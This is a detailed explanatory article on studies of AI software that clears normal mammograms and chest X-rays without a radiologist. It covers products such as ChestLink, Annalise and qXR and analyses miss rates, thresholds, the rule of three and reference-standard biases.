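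Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, count these two kinds of miss separately. They ran Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next year, on 114,229 past screening mammograms from one US site. Doctors diagnosed cancer within a year after 864 of these exams, a prevalence of 0.76%. In the US, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. The last column shows how many more cancers would have been missed with clearing, assuming radiologists read the remaining exams exactly as before.

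| Mirai threshold | Cleared share | Cancers among cleared exams | Cancers the radiologist had recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.9% | 3 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 36.0% | 49 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 56.0% | 123 | 75 |
| 0.20 | 74.6% | 223 | 141 |

Radiologists might read the remaining exams better than before, since they would have fewer to read and cancer would be more common among them. At the 0.05 threshold, those exams include 129 cancers that radiologists had originally missed. If radiologists now caught 30 of these, or 23%, the programme would miss no more cancers than before. Bernstein and colleagues use a catch rate of 30% as an illustration and say that nobody knows the true figure. At the 0.20 threshold, the remaining exams include only 66 such cancers, so even if radiologists found every one, the programme would still miss 75 more cancers than before.

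The 0.20 threshold comes from Youden's J, a standard statistical method that picks the score with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This gives a percentage point of each equal weight. In this dataset, a point of sensitivity is about 9 cancers and a point of specificity is about 1,130 normal exams. Using Youden's J therefore means accepting one missed cancer to save about 131 reads. Few screening programmes would agree to that trade if it were stated explicitly. Bernstein and colleagues do not recommend either threshold, and Mirai is a risk model, not a product certified for clearing exams.

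The usual approach is to choose a threshold for an existing model. *TRUST* (2026) instead builds the criterion for dismissing exams into the model's training. This makes sense in principle, because ordinary training does not especially reward a network for getting the lowest scores right, and those scores matter for clearing exams.

The number of new misses depends on how closely the software and the radiologist agree. Mastrianni and colleagues proved that, for several common statistical models, clearing exams works better when the two agree more about diseased patients and less about healthy ones. If the radiologist would have missed every cancer that the software clears, the software adds no missed cancers. Clearing healthy women whom the radiologist would have recalled spares them a false alarm.

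The loss in sensitivity differed widely between the two largest examples. In mammograms from Stockholm, a commercial system had a correlation of 0.67 with the radiologist on cancers. Clearing half of the healthy exams lowered the radiologist's sensitivity by at most 0.2 percentage points in any group of women with similar breast density. In images from Emory University in Atlanta, the runner-up from a public programming competition had a correlation of 0.40, and clearing half of the healthy images lowered sensitivity from 76.3% to 69.7%. The Stockholm software was also more accurate overall, so agreement explains only part of the difference.

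### One result, three miss rates

At the 99.0% setting, the software in the Danish study cleared 12 abnormal exams. That is 0.6% of all exams, 3.4% of cleared exams and 1.0% of abnormal exams. Any of these percentages could appear in a summary as "the miss rate".

| | Misses | Of all exams | Of cleared exams | Of abnormal exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals, 99.0% setting | 12 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
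| Same setting, 100,000 exams at 1% prevalence | 10 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 1.0% |
| US mammograms, Mirai threshold of 0.20 | 223 | 0.20% | 0.26% | 25.8% |

The bottom row shows how badly the choice can mislead. The software clears more than a quarter of all the women with cancer, yet a woman it clears has only a 0.26% chance of a cancer diagnosis in the next year.

Dividing misses by all exams gives the smallest miss rate, unless the software clears every exam or every exam is abnormal. It also makes software that clears very few exams look better, because exams sent to a radiologist add to the denominator but not to the misses. *Large-Scale Study on AI’s Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs*, which covered 14,057 outpatients, reports a miss rate of 0.3% of all cases. The same misses are 1.1% of abnormal exams and about 1.5% of cleared exams. The paper's "sensitivity" of 29.1% is the share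 of normal exams that the software recognised as normal, which most other studies would call specificity.

*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* gives an example of a high negative predictive value that means little. In one emergency department, software had a negative predictive value of 99.7% for pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), although it missed one of the four cases among 346 patients.

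The best denominator for the miss rate depends on the question. A patient whose exam was reported normal wants to know the rate among cleared exams. A health service can use the rate among all exams to estimate how many abnormal exams the software will miss in a year. The rate among abnormal exams is much better for comparing two products or judging whether software is good at finding disease, because it does not automatically improve when the patients are healthier.

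### What a study with no misses can prove

Some studies report that the software missed nothing. By the *rule of three*, if there are no misses in n exams, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true miss rate is about 3 ÷ n. The same rule applies when a hospital runs the software under supervision.

If the true miss rate is q, the chance of seeing no misses in n exams is (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of q that makes this chance 5%. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − q) = −3.0, to one decimal place. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so the upper limit is about 3 ÷ n.

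Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit the rule to the statistician Hanley and say that it works for n above 30. They wanted to remind surgeons that a run of operations without a disaster does not make the risk zero. Bland, in *Detecting a single event*, uses a stricter two-sided limit, which is 0.37% rather than 0.3% for 1,000 exams. Either limit is acceptable, but a study should state which one it used.

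To support a claim of 99.9% sensitivity, a study has to rule out a miss rate above 0.1%. By the rule of three, this takes 3,000 abnormal exams with no misses. If the software misses one, the study needs about 4,700. The Danish study had one miss among 1,231 abnormal exams, which gives an upper limit of about 0.4% for the miss rate. The true sensitivity at that setting could therefore be as low as 99.6%, which would mean four times as many misses as 99.9% implies.

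Collecting 3,000 abnormal exams is feasible in a hospital where most patients are ill. At a prevalence of 1%, collecting that many takes 300,000 exams, and each one needs a reference standard. Even PRAIM, the German study of 461,818 women, found fewer than 3,000 cancers.

The n for estimating sensitivity is the number of abnormal exams the software processed, which can be far smaller than the number of cleared exams checked. Suppose a screening programme with 1% prevalence checks 1,000 cleared exams and finds no misses. The rule of three puts the miss rate among cleared exams below 0.3%. But at the 99.0% setting, software that clears 1,000 exams has processed only about 2,100, of which about 21 are abnormal. Flagging all 21 is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 87%, so the check gives little information about how often the software misses disease.

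A threshold chosen after the test scores are known can also guarantee that no cancers are missed. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) sets its threshold at the score of the lowest-scoring cancer in the test set. This would clear 43.8% of exams with no cancers missed, but any software would miss none if its threshold were chosen this way. Future cancers might well score lower. If the test set has 100 cancers, the expected miss rate for future cancers is about 1%, and the rule of three still gives an upper limit of about 3%.

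The Danish researchers also chose their thresholds to give sensitivities of 99.9%, 99.0% and 98.0% in the same patients they tested, so a hospital that copied the thresholds could get different sensitivities. Fixing the threshold before the study begins avoids this problem. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* did this with another chest X-ray product, using the manufacturer's threshold unchanged on all 920 patients.

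A larger sample cannot correct for a reference standard that is wrong more often than the software. The 99.9% sensitivity setting in the Danish study achieved that figure only if two radiologists were right to label 179 of the 180 cleared exams as unremarkable. If they had overlooked a real finding in five of those 179, the software would have made six misses instead of one, and its sensitivity would be 99.5%.

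## What studies of ChestLink found

Researchers have tested ChestLink on X-rays from four Danish hospitals, primary care clinics in Oulu, Finland, hospitals in Birmingham and a university hospital in Leiden, the Netherlands. Radiologists or other trained staff also read the exams at all these sites, as they did in Oxipit's own 500,000-image pilot. The results therefore show which exams ChestLink would have cleared and what it would have missed, but not what happens to patients when no human reads the image.

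### The patients and the reference standards

The smallest study, by Plesner and colleagues, had the strongest reference standard. It used consecutive X-rays of emergency patients, inpatients and outpatients, taken at the Danish hospitals in January 2020. Two chest radiologists labelled the X-rays and a third settled their disagreements. None of them could see ChestLink's output, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*.

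In Oulu, Keski-Filppula and colleagues used X-rays from 2019 and 2020. The city's primary care centres mostly treat people with stable chronic illnesses or acute illnesses that do not need hospital care, so these patients were probably healthier than the Danish ones. The researchers had no data on age or other characteristics to confirm this. They treated the original radiologists' reports as correct, except for the 156 disputed exams, which two radiologists re-read.

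Birmingham supplied by far the most exams. The radiologist Sonam Vadera and colleagues collected 82,761 reports on inpatients and outpatients and used a language-processing tool to sort them into normal and abnormal, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. They then compared the reports with ChestLink's output.

The Leiden figures come from a case study on Oxipit's website. It covers about 20,000 X-rays, some from the archive and some that ChestLink processed as they arrived, but gives no reference standard.

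Several entries in this table are calculated from the published figures.

| | Danish hospitals | Oulu | Birmingham | Leiden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 1,529 | 9,579 | 82,761 | About 20,000 |
| Share of exams that were normal | 28% | 48% | 45% | About 50% |
| Normal reporting fraction | 28% | 36% | About 26% | About 30–40% |
| Cleared share | 8.5% | 17.8% | About 12% | 15–20% |
| Cleared exams with any finding | 10 of 130 | 156 of 1,701 | 426 of about 10,000 | No count given |
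| Serious misses, as each study defined them | 1 | 9 | 15 | No count given |

The share of exams cleared in the Danish study is given here as 8.5%, not the published 7.8%, because it includes the ten abnormal exams that ChestLink cleared by mistake. In Birmingham, ChestLink cleared 9,821 exams. It is unclear whether that number includes the 426 with a reported finding, but the share cleared is about 12% either way.

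### How much reading ChestLink would remove

Oxipit claims that ChestLink may automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting. The results from the Danish hospitals and Birmingham were below that range, and those from Oulu and Leiden were only at the bottom of it.

The top of the range, 40% of exams, would be hard to reach almost anywhere. ChestLink cleared 36% of the normal exams at Oulu, and at that rate it could not clear 40% of all exams even if every patient were healthy. The highest rate in the tests that Keski-Filppula and colleagues mention was 55%, which would still require about 73% of exams to be normal. A programme of preventive check-ups might have both that rate and that share of normal exams, but a hospital full of ill patients won't.

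The mix of patients explains much of the difference between sites. ChestLink cleared about the same fraction of normal exams in Birmingham as in Denmark, but a far larger share of Birmingham's exams were normal. Patient mix also mattered within the Danish study, where ChestLink correctly cleared 11.6% of outpatients' X-rays and 6.2% of those from other patients, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*.

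The share of exams that ChestLink can clear also depends on which exams are counted, as *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* points out. Plesner and colleagues counted only X-rays taken from back to front. Hospitals also take many X-rays at the bedside, which ChestLink cannot clear, so its share of all chest X-rays would be lower than 8.5%. In Oulu, the 1,701 cleared exams were 17.0% of the 10,000 that the researchers started with.

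The review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* mixes up these denominators. It lists the Danish result as 28% in a column that mostly gives the share of all exams cleared, and reports that this share ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% across its 11 studies. With the right figure for Denmark, the range would start at 8.5%. The review also rates the Danish study as having a high risk of bias, partly because its patients were not typical of the general population. This is a fair objection to using ChestLink for screening, the review's subject, but much less so for a hospital whose patients resemble those in the study.

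Radiologists and trainees at the Leiden hospital read 80 to 100 chest X-rays a day and spend about three to four minutes on each, according to Oxipit. If ChestLink cleared 15% to 20% of them, it would remove 12 to 20 reads, or between 36 and 80 minutes of work a day. The true saving is probably smaller, because normal exams tend to be quicker to read. For now, a doctor in Leiden still has to validate each result. The hospital is modelling a slightly lower sensitivity, at which ChestLink would clear more exams but miss more findings.

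### What ChestLink missed

In the Danish study, ChestLink classified 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays as not clearly normal, a sensitivity of 99.1%. It cleared the other ten along with 120 normal X-rays, so one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal.

Only one of the ten X-rays had a finding that the chest radiologists classed as critical. The patient was a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness, whose X-ray showed very faint signs of pneumonia. The radiologist who wrote the original report had also called it normal. A CT scan five hours later showed the infection clearly. The other nine X-rays were in the two less serious groups, "other remarkable" and "unremarkable". Among outpatients, ChestLink missed no critical or "other remarkable" findings.

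Louis Plesner told RSNA that the team could not find any X-ray on which the software had made a major mistake. This is encouraging, especially as the sample included 617 critical X-rays. But ChestLink cleared only 130 exams, and one of them was a critical miss. That result is compatible with a true rate of critical misses among cleared exams of up to about 3.6%, or one in 28, so the study alone is not enough to reassure a patient whose X-ray ChestLink had cleared.

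The nine abnormalities missed in Oulu were mild. Four patients had a slightly enlarged heart, four had part of a lung that looked slightly whiter than normal, and one had a small amount of fluid around one lung. Keski-Filppula and colleagues argue that none of these put a patient in immediate danger. They write that an enlarged heart is rarely an emergency and that a little fluid has little clinical relevance. The whiter areas might have been mild bronchopneumonia, but radiologists often disagree about this finding, and doctors mostly diagnose and treat the illness based on the patient's condition.

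The study's claim that the danger is small is probably right, but its conclusion that there was "effectively no compromise on patient safety" goes a bit further than the argument supports. An enlarged heart and fluid around a lung can be signs of heart failure, and a primary care doctor would want to know about them even if nobody had to act that day.

ChestLink missed no tumours, collapsed lungs or large areas of pneumonia in Oulu. The Danish pneumonia and the nine Oulu misses comprised five faint signs of possible infection, four borderline heart sizes and one small pool of fluid. Missing faint and borderline findings is less worrying than occasionally overlooking something obvious. A doctor would often have other evidence of an infection, such as a fever, whereas a small tumour may cause no symptoms.

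In Birmingham, 426 of the exams that ChestLink cleared had an abnormal report, and the study classed 15 of these as clinically significant, or about one in 650 cleared exams. AuntMinnie does not identify the 15 findings, so it is unclear from the number alone whether they were more like the Oulu misses or more like missed cancers.

Vadera explains in *Sonam Vadera*, a fellowship profile, that the Birmingham team also audited the errors using the Medical Algorithmic Audit, a framework for detecting the errors and failure modes of medical AI. A failure mode is a situation in which software repeatedly goes wrong, such as with a certain type of finding, patient or X-ray machine. Looking for these is more useful than counting misses. If most of the 15 significant misses came from a single machine, the hospital could stop ChestLink from clearing exams from that machine. If most were nodules hidden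 behind the heart, the developers could retrain it on nodules in that position. If the misses had nothing in common, a hospital could do little except lower the threshold.

The audit was led by Aditya Kale, a radiologist who, according to Oxipit's *Dr. Aditya Kale*, led the largest retrospective study in the UK. Local audits like this make sense because AI tools often perform differently on real-world data than on the data used to develop and test them, as Vadera says in HTN (2024).

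The Birmingham count of significant misses, like Oulu's, depends heavily on which findings the reviewers dismissed. They dismissed 411 of 426, roughly the same share as in Oulu. Most of these were probably trivial, but if the reviewers were wrong about one in twenty of them, the count would rise from 15 to about 36.

### Errors that the reference standards would hide

A study that uses radiologists' reports as the truth cannot count findings that the reports left out. In the Danish study, chest radiologists found something critical in 39 of the roughly 690 X-rays treated as normal in the original reports. Primary care patients are healthier, so the rate of missed critical findings in Oulu was presumably much lower, but it was unlikely to be zero.

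The text-analysis software had classed the reports of 1,499 cleared exams as normal. Keski-Filppula and colleagues read all of these reports and found eight that described an abnormality, including a suspected rib fracture and three suspected areas of infection. The two radiologists looked at the images from these eight exams and judged each to be normal or to show only insignificant findings. Nobody looked again at the images from the other 1,491.

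The second look could therefore only reduce the number of misses. The reviewers presumably also knew that ChestLink had cleared every exam they saw, which may have influenced borderline decisions. The researchers acknowledge that the reviewers had no CT scans or later records to settle the question.

Oxipit supplied both ChestLink and the text-analysis software for the Oulu study, and its employee Naglis Ramanauskas was a co-author. Oxipit's announcement of the results names the four Finnish researchers but not Ramanauskas, and describes the company's role as providing the software. Oxipit's involvement is a reason to put more weight on the Danish and Birmingham studies when judging how serious the misses are. It doesn't make the Oulu results wrong, and sensitivity in the Danish study was also above 99%.

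Leiden's sensitivity of 99.9% is the hardest figure to interpret, because its meaning depends on whether findings such as a healed rib fracture counted as abnormal, and on who decided. If half of the 20,000 exams were abnormal, about ten of the 3,000 to 4,000 exams that ChestLink cleared were abnormal.

Leiden also has direct evidence that its own radiologists overlook things. Another Oxipit product it uses, which compares their reports with the images, has flagged a missed lung nodule and some subtle fractures. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes how a tool of this kind works. One algorithm scores the image, another extracts the findings from the written report, and the software looks for important findings that appear only in the image. It ignores harmless ones, such as wear in the spine. A tool like this could in principle check the exams that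 ChestLink and a radiologist both called normal. But the same company makes both products, so they may well overlook the same things.

### Whether ChestLink misses less than radiologists do

The Danish study is the main source for the argument that ChestLink is safe because it misses fewer abnormal X-rays than radiologists do. The original reports identified 779 of 1,078 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 72.3%, compared with 99.1% for ChestLink. The researchers excluded 22 reports they could not classify. For critical X-rays, sensitivity was 93.5% for the reports and 99.8% for ChestLink. Plesner told RSNA that the software was more sensitive overall than the board-certified radiologists.

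The gap of 27 percentage points comes largely from trivial findings. Of the 299 abnormal X-rays that the reports missed, 190 had only "unremarkable" findings. Radiologists at these hospitals do not routinely mention such findings, so the researchers thought the reports' sensitivity was "probably underestimated", according to Diagnostic Imaging. The reports also missed 109 X-rays with more important findings, including 39 with critical ones, while ChestLink missed ten abnormal X-rays in total.

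A bigger problem is that every abnormal exam ChestLink doesn't clear counts as detected, and it cleared only 130 of the 1,529 exams. Clearing 130 exams at random would, on average, clear 8.5% of the abnormal ones, for a sensitivity of 91.5%. That is 19 percentage points higher than the radiologists' sensitivity.

The same calculation also shows that ChestLink is good at picking out normal X-rays. The lottery's 130 cleared exams would include about 94 abnormal ones, about 52 of them critical. The exams ChestLink cleared included ten abnormal ones, one of them critical. Comparing the software's sensitivity with that of the reports is a bad way to show this ability.

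Radiologists have to decide about every exam, and if they called every slightly doubtful X-ray abnormal, they would send many healthy people for needless scans. They correctly reported 91.8% of the normal X-rays as normal, compared with 28% for ChestLink. The Danish researchers wrote that comparing the two was "not meaningful" for this reason, and that a radiologist could probably match the software by being equally cautious. This is a more careful and better interpretation of the results than the one Plesner gave RSNA.

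Nash, Kale and colleagues propose that autonomous software should at least meet the Royal College of Radiologists' standards for people who report chest X-rays. This is reasonable if the comparison covers only the exams that the software clears. If it covers all exams, software could pass by clearing almost nothing.

The comparison also penalises radiologists for leaving out findings they know are old or expected, based on earlier X-rays or the patient's history. It is unclear how much this affected the 39 critical misses. A radiologist seems more likely to leave out an old scar than a critical finding, but a report on a patient already under treatment might say only that nothing had changed.

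The chest radiologists who set the reference standard could also have been wrong. If they missed a critical finding in one of the 120 exams that ChestLink cleared and they called normal, ChestLink's critical misses would rise from one to two. They may also have reported findings that were not there, as the Oulu reviewers thought some of the original radiologists had done. In that case, some of the reports counted as missing a finding were correct.

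### Misses that removing the radiologist would add

A hospital deciding whether to use ChestLink needs to know how many more findings it would miss with the software than without it. In the Danish study, ChestLink would not have increased the number of missed critical findings, because the report had already missed the pneumonia in the man whose X-ray ChestLink would have cleared. The reports had also missed critical findings on 38 other exams. ChestLink would have sent those exams to a radiologist, who might well have missed the findings again.

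The radiologist might have looked harder at an exam that ChestLink had not cleared, but that was only a weak sign of a problem. Of the 1,399 exams it did not clear, 78% were abnormal, compared with 72% of all the exams. The hospitals would therefore probably have had about as many critical misses as before. The evidence for this is much better than the evidence for the stronger claim that the software misses less than radiologists.

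Using the original report as the reference standard is less of a weakness for this question, because a finding that both the radiologist and ChestLink overlooked would have gone unreported with or without the software. In Oulu and Birmingham, the misses were all findings that a person had reported and ChestLink would have left out, so using the software would have added those misses.

ChestLink made nine significant misses in 9,579 exams in Oulu, or about one in 1,100, and 15 in 82,761 in Birmingham, or about one in 5,500. Some of the difference may be due to what each study counted, since Oulu included "potentially significant" findings and Birmingham "clinically significant" ones. At a hospital like Leiden's, which takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, ChestLink would add about 22 significant misses a year at Oulu's rate and about four at Birmingham's.

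These numbers don't account for advice that a radiologist gives on a normal X-ray, such as recommending a CT scan for a smoker who is losing weight. Text-analysis software that looks only for abnormal findings would class the radiologist's report as normal, so ChestLink's normal report would count as correct even though it lacked the recommendation. Leiden and Oxipit had a similar problem early on. They began working together in 2018 on software that would write complete reports, but switched to sorting normal X-rays from abnormal ones because incorporating the patient's clinical context was too difficult.

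ChestLink saved about 190 reads for each additional significant miss in Oulu and about 650 in Birmingham. At Leiden's pace of three to four minutes a read, that saves a radiologist roughly 9 to 13 hours per miss in Oulu and 33 to 44 in Birmingham. This seems a good exchange if the miss is a slightly enlarged heart and the radiologist spends the time on patients who have waited a month for a report, but it would be much worse if even a few of Birmingham's 15 misses were early lung cancers.

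## What studies of other chest X-ray systems found

Other companies also sell software that can pick out normal chest X-rays. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a year-long test of one such product, Annalise CXR Enterprise, at five hospital sites of the NHS, the UK's public health service. The Danish researchers had tried the same product at three thresholds. The NHS test was a *silent trial*, meaning that the software ran on live exams but its output did not affect anyone's care. Radiologists reported the exams as usual, and the researchers compared those reports with the software's results.

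### Thirty-one significant misses in a year

The software cleared 12,422 of 63,083 exams, or 20%. It had a sensitivity of 97%, a specificity of 35% and a negative predictive value of 94% when measured against the reports. The negative predictive value seems alarming, because it means about 750 of the cleared exams had an abnormal report.

Most of the 750 were not serious misses. A language-processing tool had sorted the reports into normal and abnormal, and the researchers found that it had labelled 412 exams wrongly. If all of these were cleared exams, as seems likely, about 340 real disagreements remained. Experts judged 31 of these disagreements to be clinically significant misses.

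Storey and colleagues report significant misses in 0.05% of all exams. Among the exams the software cleared, the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400. This estimate is based on only 31 misses, so allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 590 to one in 280. Annalise's rate falls between ChestLink's rates of one in 190 cleared exams in Oulu and one in 650 in Birmingham.

Most of the missed findings were "subtle or overlapping lesions". An overlapping lesion is presumably one partly hidden by a rib, the heart or another structure. People also find such lesions hard to see, but the radiologist had reported the finding in all 31 cases, so relying on the software would have added 31 misses across the five sites in a year. The description could cover anything from a faint patch of infection to an early tumour, and the number of tumours matters more than the exact total.

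The researchers suggest that hospitals could move nearly a fifth of exams down the reporting queue. This is more cautious than leaving them unread, because a radiologist would eventually find the 31 lesions. Some patients would wait longer for a diagnosis, however.

### Results from other products

Other studies report very different shares of X-rays cleared. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR3 on 1,670 X-rays that two Dutch hospitals took in October 2016. Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues studied red dot, from the British company Behold.ai, in *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023). They used X-rays that general practitioners (GPs) had requested from two English hospital trusts over six weeks.

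Two more studies tested qXR, from the Indian company Qure.ai. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Stratify Normal versus Abnormal Chest X-rays* (Blake, Das and colleagues, 2023) used exams from hospitals in East Kent, England. The other study covered 1.3 million residence visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Qure.ai summarises it in *Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Ray Classification at Visa Screening Centers in UAE* (2024). The detailed UAE counts below come from the evidence review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. Several other entries are calculated from the published figures.

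| | Exams | Share abnormal | Cleared share | Cleared exams with any finding | Serious misses, as each study defined them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five NHS sites (Annalise) | 63,083 | About 47% | 19.7% | About 750 of 12,422, before corrections | 31 |
| Dutch hospitals, strict threshold (Lunit) | 1,670 | 71% | 18.8% | 60 of 314 | 4 |
| Dutch hospitals, default threshold (Lunit) | 1,670 | 71% | 45.1% | 311 of 753 | 28 |
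| English GP patients (red dot) | 4,654 | Unknown | 20.0% | 36 of 930 | 0 |
| East Kent (qXR) | 993 | 61% | 26.7% | 2 of 265 | Not graded |
| UAE visa centres (qXR) | 1,309,443 | 1.5% | 71.5% | 749 of 936,252 | Not graded |

### Sick patients and visa applicants

The two qXR studies show how much the share of exams cleared depends on who is being X-rayed. The software cleared nearly the same proportion of normal exams in East Kent (67%) as in the UAE (72%), but only 39% of the East Kent exams were normal, compared with 98.5% in the UAE. Clearing normal exams at the UAE rate would have raised the share of all East Kent exams cleared only from 27% to about 29%.

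In the UAE, the software missed 749 abnormal exams, or one in every 1,250 exams it cleared. Clearing the same number of exams at random would have missed about 14,000. The 749 misses were 3.8% of all the abnormal exams. In East Kent, it cleared two of 603 abnormal exams, or 0.3%. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, because two misses in 603 are compatible with a true miss rate of at most about 1.2%.

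The spectrum effect would predict lower sensitivity in a healthy population, where more of the disease is early or mild. The studies also had different reference standards, and they may have used different software versions or thresholds. Blake and colleagues had two senior radiologists label every exam. The UAE study compared the software with the centres' radiologists, so in some of the 749 exams, a radiologist may have reported something that was not there. According to Qure.ai's summary, the UAE study also defined abnormality mainly in terms of tuberculosis, because the X-ray is meant to keep infectious disease from spreading. An old rib fracture may not have counted as a finding.

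Radiologists still read the UAE exams, and the study measured how often qXR agreed with them. *AI to detect TB at medical fitness centres in UAE*, a newspaper report by Al Hammadi, also describes radiologists approving the final reports, with AI reducing the time this takes. The 71.5% is therefore the share that qXR would have cleared, and the study doesn't show what happens to visa applicants whose X-rays no radiologist reads.

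The radiologists may also have known the software's result. Qure.ai presents qXR as part of the centres' workflow during the study, and 88% of the respondents to its survey noticed faster turnaround after AI was introduced. If radiologists saw "normal" before reading an image, the study would have counted some of the software's misses as agreements.

A second system was tested on more than a million chest X-rays in Abu Dhabi. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI algorithm validated for tuberculosis screening*, the health company M42 built AIRIS-TB to automate reports on X-rays with no findings, and says it missed no tuberculosis and 1.57% of abnormal exams, compared with 1.85% for radiologists. However, Capital Health Screening Centre's *CHSC Performs 2,000 AI Chest X-Rays Daily* (2024) describes the software as highlighting areas for a radiologist to review, which also sounds like assisted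 reading.

### What each study counted as a finding

The Dutch study shows the effect of definitions most clearly, because three chest radiologists sorted its exams into five groups. They called 479 exams normal. Another 332 had clinically irrelevant findings such as a pacemaker or a worn spine, 339 had clinically relevant ones such as an enlarged heart, 501 had urgent ones such as a possible pneumonia, and 19 had critical ones such as a collapsed lung.

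At the strict threshold, the software cleared 314 exams. Of these, 254 were normal, 45 had irrelevant findings, 11 had relevant ones and four had urgent ones. The paper gives three negative predictive values for these exams: 81% if any finding counts as abnormal, 94% if irrelevant findings do not, and 98% if only urgent and critical findings do.

The 98% comes from dividing 254 normal exams by 258, which leaves out the other 56 cleared exams. Four of all 314 cleared exams were urgent misses, a rate of 1.3%, or one in 79. This is about five times the rate of significant misses at the five NHS sites, though the Dutch "urgent" and British "clinically significant" categories may not cover the same findings.

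In the GP study, the 36 errors included ten long-standing bone changes, such as old fractures and extra ribs. Another nine were poor-quality images, which the study defined as abnormal. Three patients had an azygos lobe, a harmless variation in the shape of the lung. Staff at the hospitals said doctors would not have mentioned many of these findings in practice, and a looser definition of normal reduced the errors from 36 to 22.

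Smith and colleagues report that none of the 36 was clinically significant, but this depends partly on which findings they counted as significant. Their list includes lung masses, nodules, fluid and pneumothorax, but not pneumonia or a partly collapsed area of lung. The one misclassified X-ray they print shows a partly collapsed area, which the Dutch radiologists classed as urgent unless it was a thin, plate-like strip.

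The GP study is weak evidence that red dot is safer than Annalise, partly because the study is small. It found no misses in 930 cleared exams, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 0.32%, by the rule of three. If red dot missed significant findings as often as Annalise did, we would expect about two misses in 930 exams, with a one-in-ten chance of seeing none.

The rule for settling disagreements between radiologists can change the results a great deal. In East Kent, the two radiologists disagreed about 167 of the 993 exams, and the study counted every disputed exam as abnormal. The software cleared at most two of them. If the study had counted an exam as abnormal only when both radiologists called it abnormal, the number of normal exams would have risen from 390 to 557. The software would then have cleared about 47% of the normal exams instead of 67%, while still removing the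 same 265 exams from the worklist.

### What each threshold was for

*Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* shows why Lunit's default threshold, which is meant for finding disease, is a poor choice for clearing exams. Moving from the strict threshold to the default clears another 439 exams. Only 188 of these were normal, while 157 had irrelevant findings and 94 had relevant or urgent ones. The hospitals would therefore miss one more relevant or urgent finding for roughly every five additional reads they saved.

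The default threshold clears 92% of normal exams, a figure the paper calls "sensitivity". Sensitivity in the usual sense, the share of abnormal exams that the system flags, was only 74% at this threshold, so the 92% figure alone could make the system look better than it is.

The researchers chose the strict threshold using the same patients they tested the software on, setting it to clear 5% of abnormal exams. The software then cleared 53% of normal exams, whereas ChestLink cleared 28% in Danish hospitals with a similar share of normal X-rays. The researchers suggest the difference may come from using another company's software. The threshold must also matter, because ChestLink cleared fewer than 1% of abnormal exams. To tell which product is better, a hospital would need to see how many normal exams each one clears at the same sensitivity.

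For the paper on the GP study, Smith and colleagues adjusted the software's thresholds after live use so that exactly 20% of exams were cleared at each of the two hospital trusts. Behold.ai had originally set a separate threshold for each trust using about 1,000 of its past X-rays, and in live use the software cleared different shares at the two trusts. The 20% result still helps estimate how many errors there are among the lowest-scoring fifth of exams, but it does not show that a threshold chosen in advance would clear a fifth.

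### How the reference standard creates and hides misses

Researchers with 63,083 exams cannot easily ask three radiologists to reread them all, so they use software to sort the existing reports into normal and abnormal. The software can make mistakes because radiologists also mention diseases to rule them out. For example, it might label a report abnormal because it contains the word "effusion", even though the sentence says that an effusion has gone. If the X-ray AI then correctly clears that exam, the study wrongly counts a miss.

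At the five NHS sites, such labelling errors apparently made up more than half of the disagreements. Correcting them would raise the software's negative predictive value from 94% to about 97% and its sensitivity from 97% to nearly 99%. Anyone comparing products by published sensitivity could easily mistake text-mining errors for errors by the X-ray software.

Relying on reports also hides real misses, as in Oulu, whenever the radiologist overlooked the same finding. A text-mining tool can hide more misses by failing to detect a finding that the radiologist reported. At the NHS sites, the software and the labels agreed on about 11,670 normal exams. Experts reviewed only the disagreements, so they could not find any misses among the exams where the two agreed.

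Even a low error rate in such a large group would matter. Suppose one in 500 of those exams had a significant finding that both the radiologist and the software had overlooked. That would add 23 misses, raising the total from 31 to 54. The patients would have been no worse off with the software than without it, but the true chance that a cleared exam contains a significant finding would be nearly twice the published figure. The Dutch researchers make a similar criticism of the Oulu study, writing that having experts review only the disagreements biased ChestLink's results.

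Having a panel read every exam avoids most of this problem. The Dutch radiologists could find things that both the software and the first radiologist had missed, because they could see the original report and, in 95% of cases, a side view, which Lunit's software does not analyse. But they had no access to CT scans while labelling, and the four urgent misses show how much this can matter.

One of the four was a mass at the root of the left lung, which all three radiologists had called urgent and a CT scan confirmed. The paper suggests that the software made this serious miss because it checks for widening only in the upper part of the space between the lungs. Another was a small nodule that two of the three radiologists had called urgent. Earlier and later CT scans showed that it was a harmless lymph node, so clearing the exam did no damage. The other two, a small patch beside the heart and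 suspected scarring from tuberculosis, remained unconfirmed. The true number of urgent misses is therefore between one and three.

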